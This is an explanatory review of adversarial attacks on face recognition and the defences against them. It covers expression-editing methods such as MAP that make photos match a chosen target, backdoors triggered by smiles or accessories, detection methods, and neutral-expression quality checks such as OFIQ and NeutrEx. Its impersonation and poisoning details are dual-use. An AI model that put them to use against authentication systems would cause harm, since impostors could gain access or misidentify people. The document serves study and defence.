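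Someone protecting a photograph rarely has access to the recognition model that will search for it. MAP therefore trains against M other models, called surrogates, in the hope that a change that misleads all of them will also mislead an unfamiliar one. If fᵢ(x) is the embedding that surrogate i computes from picture x, the identity loss is:

L_A = (1/M) Σᵢ [1 − cos(fᵢ(x_p), fᵢ(x_t))]

The loss is zero when the embeddings of the edited face and the target point in the same direction in every surrogate. With three surrogates and cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is 0.5.

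For the expression, MAP uses CLIP, a pair of networks that convert pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. E_text is the caption network and E_image is the picture network:

Δ_text = E_text("a photo of surprised face") − E_text("a photo of face")

Δ_image = E_image(x_p) − E_image(x_o)

L_E = 1 − cos(Δ_text, Δ_image)

This loss is small when the edit moves the picture in the same direction as the word "surprised" moves the caption. It depends only on direction, so it does not set how surprised the face should look.

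Another loss stops the face from distorting. A separate program marks landmarks on both faces. Let vᵢ be the position of landmark i, and let Δvᵢ be vᵢ minus the average position of the neighbouring landmarks. The smoothness loss is the average, over the chosen landmarks, of

|Δvᵢ in x_o − Δvᵢ in x_p|

This loss adds only a small penalty for raising a whole eyebrow, because most of its landmarks move together, and a larger one for moving one end alone. In an example edited without the loss, part of the eyebrow disappeared.

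For one dataset, CelebA-HQ, the total loss was:

L = 0.5 L_A + 0.08 L_E + 4 L_LS + 0.1 L_P + 0.5 L_1 + 0.05 L_D

L_LS is the smoothness loss. L_P estimates how different the two pictures look to a person, and L_1 is the average difference between their pixels. L_D measures how well the network still predicts noise, which helps it keep producing realistic faces. L_A and L_E are both one minus a cosine, so their weights are directly comparable, and identity is weighted about six times as heavily as expression.

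### When identity and expression conflict

A change that brings the face closer to the target may make it look less surprised. MAP deals with this by adjusting the gradients, the lists of numbers that measure how each loss would change if each network weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Let g_A be the gradient of the identity loss, and let u_E be a vector of length 1 in the direction of the expression loss's gradient. If their dot product g_A · u_E is negative, a step that reduces the identity loss will increase the expression loss. MAP removes the conflicting part:

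g_A′ = g_A − min(0, g_A · u_E) u_E

For a network with only two weights, take g_A = (3, −1) and u_E = (0, 1). The dot product is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, so

g_A′ = (3, −1) − (−1)(0, 1) = (3, 0)

With the correction, training moves the weights in the direction (−3, 0) instead of (−3, 1). This leaves the expression loss roughly unchanged, whereas moving along the second component would have increased it. If the dot product is positive, the two goals are compatible and the gradient stays as it is.

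MAP corrects the expression gradient in the same way and repeats the process in every layer. Gradients from a small batch of pictures are noisy, so MAP takes the reference direction from a running average that weights its previous value at 95% and the newest batch at 5%.

### Results on models left out of training

Le and Woo edited 1,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA-HQ and 332 photographs from LADN, a make-up dataset, to make face recognition match them to four target people. They trained MAP against three of four recognition models at a time and tested it on the fourth. An edit succeeded if the fourth model matched it to the target at a threshold with a 1% false match rate.

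The table compares MAP with DiffAM, the most successful make-up method in their tests.

| Model left out | DiffAM, CelebA-HQ | MAP, CelebA-HQ | DiffAM, LADN | MAP, LADN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 92.0% | 93.3% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| IR152 | 63.1% | 79.0% | 66.8% | 91.2% |
| FaceNet | 64.7% | 72.4% | 65.4% | 86.4% |
| MobileFace | 83.4% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 96.5% |

Averaged over all eight tests, MAP succeeded 88.5% of the time, DiffAM 77.9%, and the best noise method 50.1%. Unedited photographs matched the target 4.6% of the time. The paper's advertised gain of "up to 11%" is MAP's average gain over DiffAM in percentage points. The gains in individual tests range from 1 to 24 points.

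Differences of this size can also come from how a test is set up. *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same four models, and DiffAM averaged 70.2% on LADN, compared with 80.0% in Le and Woo's tests.

Matching the target also doesn't prove that an edit hides the original person. If the person's embedding and the target's are at right angles, and the edited face's embedding lies halfway between them, its cosine similarity with each is cos 45°, or about 0.71. The thresholds that Wang and colleagues list for these models range from 0.167 to 0.409, so the edited face would match both people.

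Le and Woo's identification test is therefore more informative. They took edited photographs of 500 people and searched for matches in a database that held another picture of each person, plus the four targets. The target came first in 45.0% to 57.9% of searches, depending on the model, and 51.8% on average. In the rest, someone else came first, quite possibly the person in the photograph.

The methods were also tested on Face++, a commercial service that scores the similarity of two faces from 0 to 100. MAP's pictures had the highest average similarity to the target, 8% above the next best method on CelebA-HQ and 10% above it on LADN. But an average does not show how many pictures would pass a particular threshold.

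MAP scored better than DiffAM on two of three measures of image quality. Its FID, which measures how far a set of edited pictures differs statistically from real ones, was lower (24.2 against 26.1, where lower is better), and its pixels were closer to the originals. It was slightly worse on a measure of local structure (0.876 against 0.886, where higher is better). Adv-Makeup, which adds only eye shadow, did best on all three measures but misled the models in just 14.7% of cases. When 25 people chose which edits they would use on social networks, they picked MAP 35.7% of the time.

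### What the expression contributes

Le and Woo removed parts of MAP one at a time and measured the effect on IR152, using one target. The middle columns show the success rate at three false match rates.

| Version | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAP | 95.4% | 80.3% | 60.5% | 21.5 |
| No expression loss | 95.6% | 85.0% | 67.0% | 24.1 |
| No gradient correction | 90.5% | 71.2% | 50.9% | 24.5 |
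| No running average | 93.6% | 76.5% | 56.8% | 22.5 |
| No landmark smoothness | 94.8% | 78.8% | 56.4% | 23.6 |

MAP misled the model more often without the expression loss, but the pictures looked less realistic. The new expression therefore helps disguise the change of identity but makes that change slightly less effective. Le and Woo suggest that MAP exploits recognition models' tendency to misread subtle emotional changes, but this result gives that idea little support.

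The experiment doesn't show what the new expression would do alone, because no version keeps the expression loss and drops the identity loss. It also doesn't compare emotions, because the main tests used only surprise, which Le and Woo chose because it can look positive or negative. Happiness appears only in an example picture. Natural surprise stayed close to neutral in Peña and colleagues' tests, so the surprised expression probably contributed little to hiding anyone here.

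An earlier method did compare expressions. In *Discrete Point-wise Attack Is Not Enough*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) described each expression as a list of action-unit strengths. They trained a generator to produce faces that both show any given expression and resemble a target to recognition models. Gradually changing the strengths from those for happiness to those for surprise produces any number of intermediate faces. They tested happy, angry, sad, surprised and expressionless versions on Face++ and a Tencent service, and the expression had little effect on the similarity to the target.

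They also give a proof that these faces form a continuous family in which every member misleads the model, but the proof assumes a well-trained generator. In practice, fewer than one in five randomly chosen expressions misled FaceNet.

Li and colleagues' edits succeeded more often when they trained against several expressions of the target. When they trained against one photograph and tested on another of the same person, 11.4% of edits succeeded on FaceNet and 43.4% on MobileFace. Training against a set of the target's expressions that did not include the test photograph raised these rates to 17.8% and 67.5%.

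### Why these edits can impersonate someone

These results are consistent with the finding by Peña and colleagues that natural expressions don't make people match someone else. MAP calculates changes that move an embedding towards a chosen stranger's, which a natural expression would do only by chance. Two strangers' embeddings are typically about 90° apart, and IR152's threshold of 0.167 corresponds to about 80°, so an edit that moves the embedding straight towards the target's needs to cover only about 10°.

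The low threshold raises MAP's success rate. On IR152, the rate fell from 80.3% to 60.5% when the false match rate was set at 0.1% instead of 1%. Le and Woo did not test the far stricter settings that many operators use.

### Models outside the usual tests

Li and colleagues, Le and Woo, and Wang and colleagues all used the same four recognition models, so their results may not apply to newer or commercial ones. Results can differ widely between models. When Lagogiannis and colleagues trained a version of the Nashville filter against ArcFace alone, ArcFace matched only 1.5% of filtered photographs to their originals, but FaceNet still matched 96.5%. When they trained the filter against two models other than FaceNet, FaceNet matched only 24.4%.

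The stronger filters sometimes altered people's noses or added ghostly shapes around them, so the researchers used the single-model versions in their acceptability study. The filters that people liked therefore worked poorly on unfamiliar models.

Mistakes in testing can also exaggerate how well protection works. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) re-tested existing protections on three models that no earlier method had trained against. On one model, a noise method called MI-FGSM protected 31.1% of pictures when the faces were not properly aligned, but 0.6% when they were. Proper alignment reduced the rate from 58.9% to 5.9% on the second model and from 32.6% to 0.7% on the third. MAP may hold up better than noise, but its results need the same check.

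### The case for using such tools

Companies have built large face databases from pictures that people posted for other reasons. *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), reports that Clearview AI and PimEyes had each collected more than 3 billion images without the knowledge or consent of the people pictured. A good edit lets someone keep a portrait on a personal website so that visitors recognise them but an automated search does not.

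Lagogiannis and colleagues imagine an activist who posts under a pseudonym. Someone photographs him in the street and searches for his face online. If his posted pictures don't match the photograph, the searcher has to investigate by hand, which takes too long for everyone at a protest. The activist can also plausibly say he used the filter because he liked it. An edited expression could offer a similar excuse.

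Critics say these tools give people a false sense of security. Lagogiannis and colleagues accept that the protection is imperfect, but argue that individuals with few resources can still benefit from delaying a powerful organisation, provided they understand the limits. Wenger and colleagues say existing tools are meant to protect against mass searches and would probably fail against someone determined to find a particular person.

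An edit protects only the picture it is applied to. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) points out that the person's other photographs remain usable for face recognition. A friend's unedited holiday photo or an old profile picture may be enough to identify the person.

Using the same target repeatedly could also let a search engine link someone's edited photographs to one another, and perhaps to those of strangers who used the same target. If two edited photographs each have a cosine of 0.5 with the target and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is enough for a match on IR152. The real figure would probably be higher for two photographs of the same person.

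The target may also be a real person, who could then appear in searches for someone else. People who only want to hide don't need a target, because they could train the edit to reduce its similarity to their own photographs.

### How the same edit could help an impostor

Li and colleagues say they aim to produce faces that can pass as a specific person in a face authentication system, and they name unauthorised access as a risk. The calculation is the same for impersonation as for privacy protection. An impostor could edit their own portrait to resemble an account holder in the software's analysis and submit it to a service that checks uploaded photographs. Staff comparing the picture with the impostor might see nothing wrong, while the software matched it to the account holder.

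This would be harder at a door camera, because the impostor would have to show the camera a print or a screen. Printing a picture and photographing it again can also blur the fine changes that mislead the model. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes this about its own protection method.

### When the operator cleans the pictures

The operator of a face database can process each picture before computing its embedding. Blurring or compression may remove fine changes, and a diffusion model can add noise and then rebuild the face. The operator can also train a network on pairs of original and protected pictures to reverse the protection.

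Zhang and colleagues tested these approaches on Fawkes and Chameleon, two tools that make small changes to pixels. After diffusion cleaning, recognition failed for 23% of pictures protected by Fawkes and 70% of those protected by Chameleon. Recognition failed for only 10% and 22% after a network trained on pairs had processed the pictures. The researchers then trained their own protection against a network that tried to undo it, and recognition failed for 91% of pictures after the same attack, compared with 24.5% without that training. A different restoration method might still succeed, because the protection was trained against only one.

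Methods that edit photographs with diffusion have a related problem, because the process can erase changes meant to mislead a recognition model. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) identifies this as a cause of low success rates. MAP partly avoids it by measuring the identity loss on the finished picture, so training favours changes that survive its own diffusion process. Those changes may not survive a diffusion process run by someone else, which Le and Woo's experiments did not test.

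Wang and colleagues tested how well Flux-Guard, which edits photographs from text prompts such as closed eyes, lipstick or a new hair colour, holds up after JPEG compression and diffusion cleaning. It stayed more successful than the other methods they compared. That suggests that a visible edit can carry changes that survive cleaning, though few of the examples involve a change of expression.

Simple blurring worked well against some attacks in a 2025 competition. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* that the winning recognition entry blurred each image before analysing it. One kind of computed noise then caused impersonation in 6.1% of attempts and evasion in 14.0%, but a grid of black lines caused evasion in 71.1%. Software that looked for altered pictures also had difficulty detecting the grid. The competition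 included no edited expressions. Blurring might remove the fine changes in a picture with an edited expression, but it would leave the shape of the mouth and brows.

### When the recogniser learns from the edits

An operator can also train the recognition model on edited pictures labeled with the correct names, so that it learns to match them to unedited ones. According to *Protego* (2025), this may weaken protection but is impractical for a large search engine, because people would have to label the pictures by hand.

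That safeguard is weak if the editing tool is public, because an operator could run it on photographs that already have names and produce as many labelled examples as needed. Social media accounts can also provide labels. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) notes that someone tracking a person may already have several protected and unprotected pictures from that person's accounts. It also found that its own protection could weaken when the tracker used a stronger model, Face++.

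Training on altered pictures does not guarantee a robust model. The competition entry that used this method did poorly, with an equal error rate of 52.5% or less against every attack type except one. But its error rate on unaltered pictures was already 39.2%, so the poor result may be due more to a weak model than to the training method.

The operator of a face recognition system has an advantage over time. Someone who posts an edited photograph cannot later improve the copies that others have saved, but the operator can run those copies through every new model, much as Petrelli and colleagues did with their recordings of people in disguise.

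## Expressions planted as triggers in training data

Someone who can tamper with a recognition model's training can make the model respond wrongly to a signal of their choice, such as a smile, without needing to disguise their face or edit their photographs. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the signal that sets it off a trigger.

Suppose a dishonest contractor trains the model for the office door. It recognises all the staff, so it passes the owner's tests. But when anyone raises their eyebrows at the camera, the model identifies them as the building manager and the door opens. If f(x) is the name the model gives to picture x, y is the right name, T(x) is a picture of the same person showing the trigger, and t is the building manager, then

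f(x) = y, but f(T(x)) = t

A backdoor makes a model match everyone who shows the trigger expression to the same target, a person the attacker chose. This allows impersonation, which natural expressions almost never achieve. It can also hide someone from a search, because the system misidentifies them as the target. A model may also fail on an expression that its training data covers poorly, but nobody intends that error or chooses whom the face is matched to.

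Tampering can hide a person without any trigger. *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) studies how to make a model forget chosen people, so that it rejects comparisons it would otherwise accept. Backdoors in face recognition usually cause false matches instead.

### Smiling at the border gate

In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) reported what they believed was the first backdoor triggered by facial characteristics. Earlier experiments had used objects such as stickers and black-rimmed glasses. A smile looks innocent and, unlike an object, can't be taken away. People using an automated border gate often have to take off hats and glasses and brush hair away from their faces, but the researchers say travellers are typically not told what expression to have.

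The researchers tested smiling, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth. They chose these four because the CelebA photographs already had labels for them and for the person's identity. They retrained part of Inception V3, a general image network, to name ten people. The backdoor was meant to make the network give the same wrong name to anyone who showed the trigger expression.

They tested two levels of poisoning, which they describe as 33% and 50%. These seem to be shares of the pictures labelled as the target, because 10 poisoned pictures alongside about 20 clean ones make 33%, and 20 alongside 20 make 50%. If so, only about 5% and 9% of the whole training set was poisoned.

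| Trigger | Success, 33% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 33% poisoned | Success, 50% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 70% | 94% | 90% | 94% |
| Arched eyebrows | 40% | 87% | 70% | 86% |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% | 96% | 60% | 94% |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% | 96% | 80% | 96% |

The smile worked best, but each success rate comes from only ten pictures. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. The drop for narrowed eyes, from 70% to 60%, is a difference of one picture. The model trained with arched eyebrows as the trigger missed the researchers' 90% target for clean accuracy, measured on 50 pictures without the trigger, so a careful buyer might have rejected it.

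The network also only classified faces as one of ten people in its training data. A border system compares embeddings of people who were not in its training data, and this experiment does not show that a smile could move such a person's embedding to a chosen record.

Sarkar and colleagues also used filters from FaceApp, a photo-editing app, as triggers for systems that check uploaded pictures. They trained a smaller network on ten other celebrities. With 15% of the training data poisoned, an artificial smile worked 89% of the time and a filter that makes people look younger worked 95% of the time. Accuracy on clean pictures was 90% and 93%, respectively. These backdoors were designed to respond to only one person's filtered pictures, which makes them harder to notice. Sarkar, Benkraouda and colleagues (2022) report in the journal version of *FaceHack* that the attacks can also work on real-time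 systems.

### How the detectors did

The researchers then tried several existing defences. Activation clustering looks for pictures that make the network's internal units respond unusually. STRIP blends each incoming picture with others and flags it if the answer hardly changes, as would happen if a planted sticker were controlling the result. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would turn every face into the same person. NNoculation retrains the model partly on noisy pictures to try to erase the backdoor.

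| Trigger | Found by activation clustering | Found by STRIP | Target found by Neural Cleanse | Success after noisy retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0% | 0% | No | 70–90% |
| Arched eyebrows | 10% | 20% | Yes | 10–20% |
| Narrowed eyes | 10% | 20% | No | 20% |
| Slightly open mouth | 60% | 30% | No | 50% |

Most of these methods work best on a small, fixed pattern, whereas a smile changes much of the face, looks different on each person and involves the same features that recognition uses. Blending two faces can also blur out a smile, while a bright sticker would still be visible.

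Sarkar and colleagues conclude that their triggers got past all the defences. That is fair for the smile but too strong for narrowed eyes. Noisy retraining cut that trigger's success from six or seven out of ten pictures to two, while clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 95%. The researchers counted the defence as a failure because they required the trigger's success rate to fall below 10%, which with ten pictures means no successes.

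### When honest people smile

The trigger pictures in the natural-expression tests were ordinary photographs of celebrities who weren't trying to fool a face recognition system. A 90% success rate for the smile therefore also means that nine out of ten ordinary smiles set off the backdoor unintentionally. Clean accuracy doesn't measure this problem, because the clean pictures lacked the trigger.

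Suppose 10,000 travellers a day use a border system with a smile backdoor. If 5% of them smile at the camera and the backdoor responds to 90% of smiles, the number of innocent people it misidentifies each day is

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 450

All 450 would match the same person. An attacker who used the backdoor once would be the 451st, and staff would probably have investigated long before then.

A rarer expression would be much harder to notice. If only one traveller in 20,000 puffs their cheeks while shutting one eye, the expected number falls to

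10,000 × (1/20,000) × 0.9 = 0.45

or about one person every two days. But an attacker would find fewer training pictures of such a face, and border staff would be more likely to look up when someone made it.

The same rates determine whether the owner finds the backdoor before using the system. If a share q of the test pictures shows the trigger and the backdoor responds to a share s of those, the chance that n independent test pictures never set it off is

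(1 − qs)^n

With 500 pictures and the rates above, that chance is about one in ten billion for the smile and 98% for the puffed cheeks. This assumes that smiles are as common in the test pictures as in the queue at the gate. A test set of neutral passport photographs would miss both backdoors.

The owner should also check which wrong names the system returns. Poor expression coverage would usually lead to errors spread over many people or to no match, while a backdoor like this one would repeatedly return the same name. This check fails if the backdoor responds only to one accomplice's smile, as in the filter experiments, because other travellers' smiles would not trigger it. Sarkar and colleagues did not test such a restricted backdoor with natural expressions.

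### What accessories show about accidental triggers

Nobody seems to have measured accidental triggering by expressions on a large scale, but there is good evidence for accessories. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and earrings. In a VGG16 model, six of the objects worked as triggers at least 98% of the time. Earrings worked 69% of the time, but 99% when the researchers digitally moved them to the middle of the face. Recognition models weight that area most heavily, and it is also where expressions appear.

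The researchers then tested 26 other accessories on the models with backdoors. More than half of them set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that did so most often. The 26 accessories set off the sunglasses backdoor less often, 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses set it off at all.

Three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their correctly labelled training pictures. When Wenger and colleagues trained new models without those volunteers, all 15 pairs of sunglasses triggered the backdoor every time. The original models had apparently learned from the correctly labelled pictures that glasses alone do not change who someone is.

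The many correctly labelled smiles in web collections should similarly make a smile backdoor harder to plant, or at least more selective. In the *FaceHack* border scenario, the clean training pictures showed expressionless faces, so nothing contradicted the link between a smile and the target. Rarer expressions such as disgust and fear may be easier to exploit. No experiment has tested this directly, but *MakeupAttack* (2024), which uses make-up styles as triggers, lists variation in expression among the reasons backdoors tend to weaken in face recognition.

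The attacker also has to reproduce the trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that backdoors trained on a fixed pattern become far less effective when the pattern's position or appearance changes. A model trained on many different smiles should tolerate more variation, but this also lets more people set off the backdoor when they smile without meaning to trigger it.

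### Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A scanner that finds a suspicious weakness in a model cannot determine whether anyone planted it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet and found 315 "natural backdoors", which behave like planted ones although nobody had poisoned the training. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them. The researchers consider both kinds equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either, but the difference matters to an investigator who wants to know whether a supplier cheated.

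It also makes a positive scan hard to interpret. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method that first computes a pattern that would make the network more likely to give faces one particular name, then searches a catalogue of hats, sunglasses and other accessories for the closest match. The right type and colour of object was among the top five candidates for 74% of the poisoned models, compared with 56% for simply trying every object.

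At the setting Raj and colleagues report, the method flagged 94% of poisoned networks but also half of the clean ones, which they take as a sign of inadvertent backdoors. If one model in 100 were poisoned, fewer than 2% of the flagged models would contain a planted backdoor. The method would need a different catalogue to find expressions used as triggers, because software cannot paste a frown onto a face the way it can paste a hat.

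Another approach is to inspect the pictures. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) used five commercial AI models that interpret images to check pictures for suspicious stickers, make-up, accessories and digital changes. A majority vote of the models caught every poisoned face picture in two small tests and wrongly flagged six of 173 clean ones. The checks did not cover real smiles, so a smile used as a trigger would probably pass. Wahida and colleagues leave natural triggers like this to future work.

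The method also repairs suspicious pictures, with a reported success rate of 100%. But it adjusts each picture until a clean model identifies the person correctly, so it requires a trustworthy model and the person's true identity. Someone cleaning labelled training data may know that identity, but it isn't known in advance when a door camera is used to identify people.

Noise-based checks for backdoors have also become less dependable. In *FIDA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in general-purpose face models, using subtle changes such as a different eyebrow shape as triggers. The backdoors evaded the noise-based checks the researchers tested. They measured the effect on software that estimates age, race and emotion, but not on software that identifies people.

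A more promising method compares whole models and makes no assumption about the trigger's size or shape. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a supplier while posing as an ordinary customer. The authority trains some clean and some deliberately poisoned models of its own, fewer than 30 in total, and measures how differently the supplier's model behaves. The suspicion score is the median distance from the clean models:

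s(θ) = median of d(θ, θᵢ)

Here θ is the supplier's model, θᵢ is one of the authority's clean models and d is the distance between them. If the distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.3. The authority uses its own models to choose a cut-off and treats any model that scores above it as poisoned.

In tests on image classifiers, the best version of the method often separated clean and poisoned models completely. It worked most reliably when the authority asked the supplier to train the model to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Berta and colleagues did not test face recognition or expressions, and the method requires a clean copy of the training data and the full training recipe. A company that buys a finished face recognition model usually has neither. If the poisoned photographs are in the dataset that the authority believes to be clean, its reference models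 will learn the same backdoor, and the supplier's model will look normal when compared with them.

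## Checking for neutral faces and correcting for expression

The simplest way to avoid errors caused by expression is to photograph people with a neutral face. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the specifications for travel documents, requires a neutral expression in passport photos (Grimmer, Veldhuis and Busch, 2024, *Efficient Expression Neutrality Estimation with Application to Face Recognition Utility Prediction*).

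Merkle and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a neutral face. Its features are usually clearly visible, whereas a squint or a wrinkle can hide or distort them. It also varies less than other expressions, because people can smile in many ways but have fewer ways to relax the face with the mouth closed. Consistency matters because a traveller's passport and border gate photographs may be taken years apart. Two smiling pictures can match very well, but a traveller is unlikely to repeat the exact smile from an old passport photograph.

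### Checks before anyone stores the picture

In countries with online passport applications, software checks applicants' uploaded photographs. *FaceOracle* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) explains that some systems can show applicants the result so they can replace a poor picture before submitting it. Passport office staff also receive the results and make the final decision. Advice to applicants has to be specific to be useful, and Merkle and colleagues give "please smile less" and "do not frown" as examples.

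Europe's Entry/Exit System, which records travellers crossing the Schengen area's external borders, has made checks for neutral faces more important. Busch (2026), in *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ*, reports that the system started on 12 October 2025, that 29 countries operate it, and that each traveller's record includes a face image and fingerprints. A grimace in that image could affect every later comparison with it.

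The international standard for measuring the quality of face images is ISO/IEC 29794-5, whose current edition dates from April 2025. ISO (2025) lists three uses for it: collecting pictures for identity documents, enrolling people in a system, and checking probe images that need an immediate response, such as those taken at a border gate. In July 2025, ISO registered a project to revise the standard.

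Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ) is free software that implements the standard's measurements. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) funds its development. Version 1.0.0 came out in November 2024, and 1.0.1 was the current release in April 2025 (Merkle, 2025, *Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ)*). According to Busch, version 2.0 was still in development in July 2026, and the developers hope to finish it by the end of 2027.

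OFIQ gives each picture a unified score from 0 to 100, which predicts how useful the picture will be for recognition. It also scores separate components, including expression neutrality, open eyes and a closed mouth. When the unified score is low, the component scores help show what to change.

Some components need only simple geometry. To check whether the mouth is closed, OFIQ divides the largest gap between the lips by the distance from the midpoint of the eyes to the chin. If the gap is 6 pixels and the distance is 120 pixels, the result is 6/120 = 0.05. This measure can detect a scream but not a wrinkled nose above closed lips, so the software also needs a broader measure of expression.

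The ISO standard requires quality software to examine one image at a time, so a neutrality score cannot show whether two pictures have the same expression. A smiling picture and a disgusted one may match badly even if they receive the same low scores as two smiling pictures that match well. Asking everyone for a neutral face avoids this problem if people comply both at enrolment and at the gate.

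### How NeutrEx measures distance from a neutral face

NeutrEx, a method published in 2023, measures how far a face's surface has moved from an average neutral position. It first estimates a 3D model of the face from a single photograph. Three groups of numbers, one each for head shape, pose and expression, control the positions of the model's 5,023 points.

The method then replaces the person's head shape with a generic one and turns the head to face straight ahead, leaving only the expression. Otherwise, a long chin or a tilted head could look like a departure from neutral. The developers averaged the expression numbers of many neutral photographs to build a reference face. If vₖ is the position of point k on the person's adjusted face and aₖ is its position on the reference face, the average distance is

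D = (1/5023) Σₖ |vₖ − aₖ|

NeutrEx converts this distance into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 · (1 − (D − D_min)/(D_max − D_min))

D_min and D_max are the ends of the range that the developers took from their training pictures. Suppose they are 2 and 12, and a new face has a distance of 5. Its score is

100 · (1 − (5 − 2)/(12 − 2)) = 70

A face at a distance of 14 would get −20, which NeutrEx raises to 0, and any result above 100 becomes 100.

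The score depends on the range of expressions in the training pictures, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that the face has a 70% chance of matching. If the most extreme training face had a distance of 22 instead of 12, the same new face would score 85. An operator therefore has to choose the cut-off by testing it on real comparisons.

The method can also show where a face differs from neutral, because it calculates a distance for every point. Large distances around the mouth and chin, for example, suggest that the person should close their mouth. However, the method requires more computation. The two networks that estimate the 3D face have about 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) in total, while the network that the developers compared it with has about 11 million.

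### Finding expressions and predicting errors

A neutrality score is useful for recognition only if low-scoring pictures are the ones that fail to match. Researchers test this with an error-versus-discard curve. They sort the pictures by score, discard the lowest-scoring ones, and recalculate the false non-match rate for the rest. The faster the rate falls, the better the score predicts errors. BSI's *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)* describes the same test for OFIQ components that could affect recognition.

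The NeutrEx developers tested it on the Multi-PIE laboratory collection. With MagFace, an open recognition model, discarding the 10% of pictures with the lowest NeutrEx scores reduced the false non-match rate to about 4%. Reaching the same rate with a simpler baseline required discarding 30%. For every 1,000 people photographed, that means 100 retakes instead of 300. NeutrEx also did better than its two baselines with a commercial recognition system and on FEAFA+, a second, less controlled collection.

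Yet one of those baselines, not NeutrEx, was the best at telling neutral faces from other expressions. It classified faces using features from an expression-recognition network. Its equal error rate, at which it mislabels neutral and non-neutral faces equally often, was 9.1% on Multi-PIE and 10.7% on FEAFA+. These figures measure errors in classifying expressions, not in recognizing people. Labeling a faint smile as neutral counts as a classification error, but a faint smile rarely stops two pictures from matching. A classifier can also reject a faint smile with high confidence, and the person then has to sit for another photograph that recognition did not need.

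NeutrEx has a different weakness, because it measures how far the face moves, not how much the embedding changes. Surprise and screams had some of the lowest scores on Multi-PIE, since dropping the jaw moves many points around the mouth and chin. In the CFEE experiment with three recognition models, however, surprise stayed closest to neutral and disgust moved furthest away. Disgust drops the jaw less, so a geometric measure may underestimate how much it harms recognition. Screams did cause the most errors for one network that de Freitas Pereira and colleagues tested, so some of NeutrEx's success on Multi-PIE may come from finding the screams. Its developers suggest trying other ways to compare 3D faces.

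### Faster measures and smiling faces

Three of the four NeutrEx developers later designed measures small enough for phones and busy gates. Grimmer and colleagues took two compact expression-recognition networks, with 5.3 million and 9.3 million parameters, and trained three kinds of classifier on their features. The score is the classifier's confidence that a face is neutral, and computing it doesn't require a 3D model of the face.

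AdaBoost and random forests, which combine many simple decision rules, were best at separating neutral from non-neutral faces, but support vector machines, which draw a boundary between the two groups, were best at predicting recognition errors. The results differed because support vector machines discarded surprised and disgusted faces first, while the other two methods mainly discarded happy ones.

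Smiles are common in training data, and recognition models handle them relatively well, so discarding smiling pictures can raise the failure rate. Suppose a test has 400 smiling pictures, of which 1% fail to match, and 600 pictures with other expressions, of which 5% fail. In total, 34 of the 1,000 pictures fail, or 3.4%. If the neutrality check discards 200 of the smiling pictures, 32 of the remaining 800 fail, or 4.0%. Grimmer and colleagues conclude that operators should adapt the neutrality check to the application and to the biases of their recognition system.

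The evaluation pictures came from only 61 people, and Grimmer and colleagues measured recognition errors with only one model, MagFace. For a model trained on more faces showing disgust, the best order for discarding pictures could be different.

No newer method seems to have replaced these. When Busch presented OFIQ's neutrality component in July 2026, he cited only NeutrEx and the 2024 measures. Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool* lists expression neutrality among the measurements the developers want to make more accurate in version 2.0.

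### People who cannot hold a neutral face

Some people cannot make a neutral face on request. Facial palsy can leave one side of the mouth drooping, some movement disorders keep the muscles moving, and babies do not follow instructions. NeutrEx compares everyone with the same average face, so it may give these people a low score even when their face is as neutral as they can make it. Advising them to smile less or stop frowning does not help.

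A low score may not mean that recognition will fail, because recognition depends on how similar two pictures of the same person are, not on how close that person's face is to the average. Someone whose mouth always droops on the left may look the same at the passport office and at the gate, and match well. People whose faces move involuntarily have a harder problem, because their pictures may also differ from each other. For both groups, a sensible rule would let staff accept the best available picture and, where possible, check whether it matches another picture of the same person.

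The check may also reject pictures of some demographic groups more often than others. IDEMIA (2024), a company that sells face recognition systems, tested OFIQ a few months before its first full release. For each quality measure, it chose the cut-off that rejected 1% of men's pictures and then counted how many women's pictures fell below it. It repeated the test for lighter and darker skin. The company reported bias in two measures, including expression neutrality.

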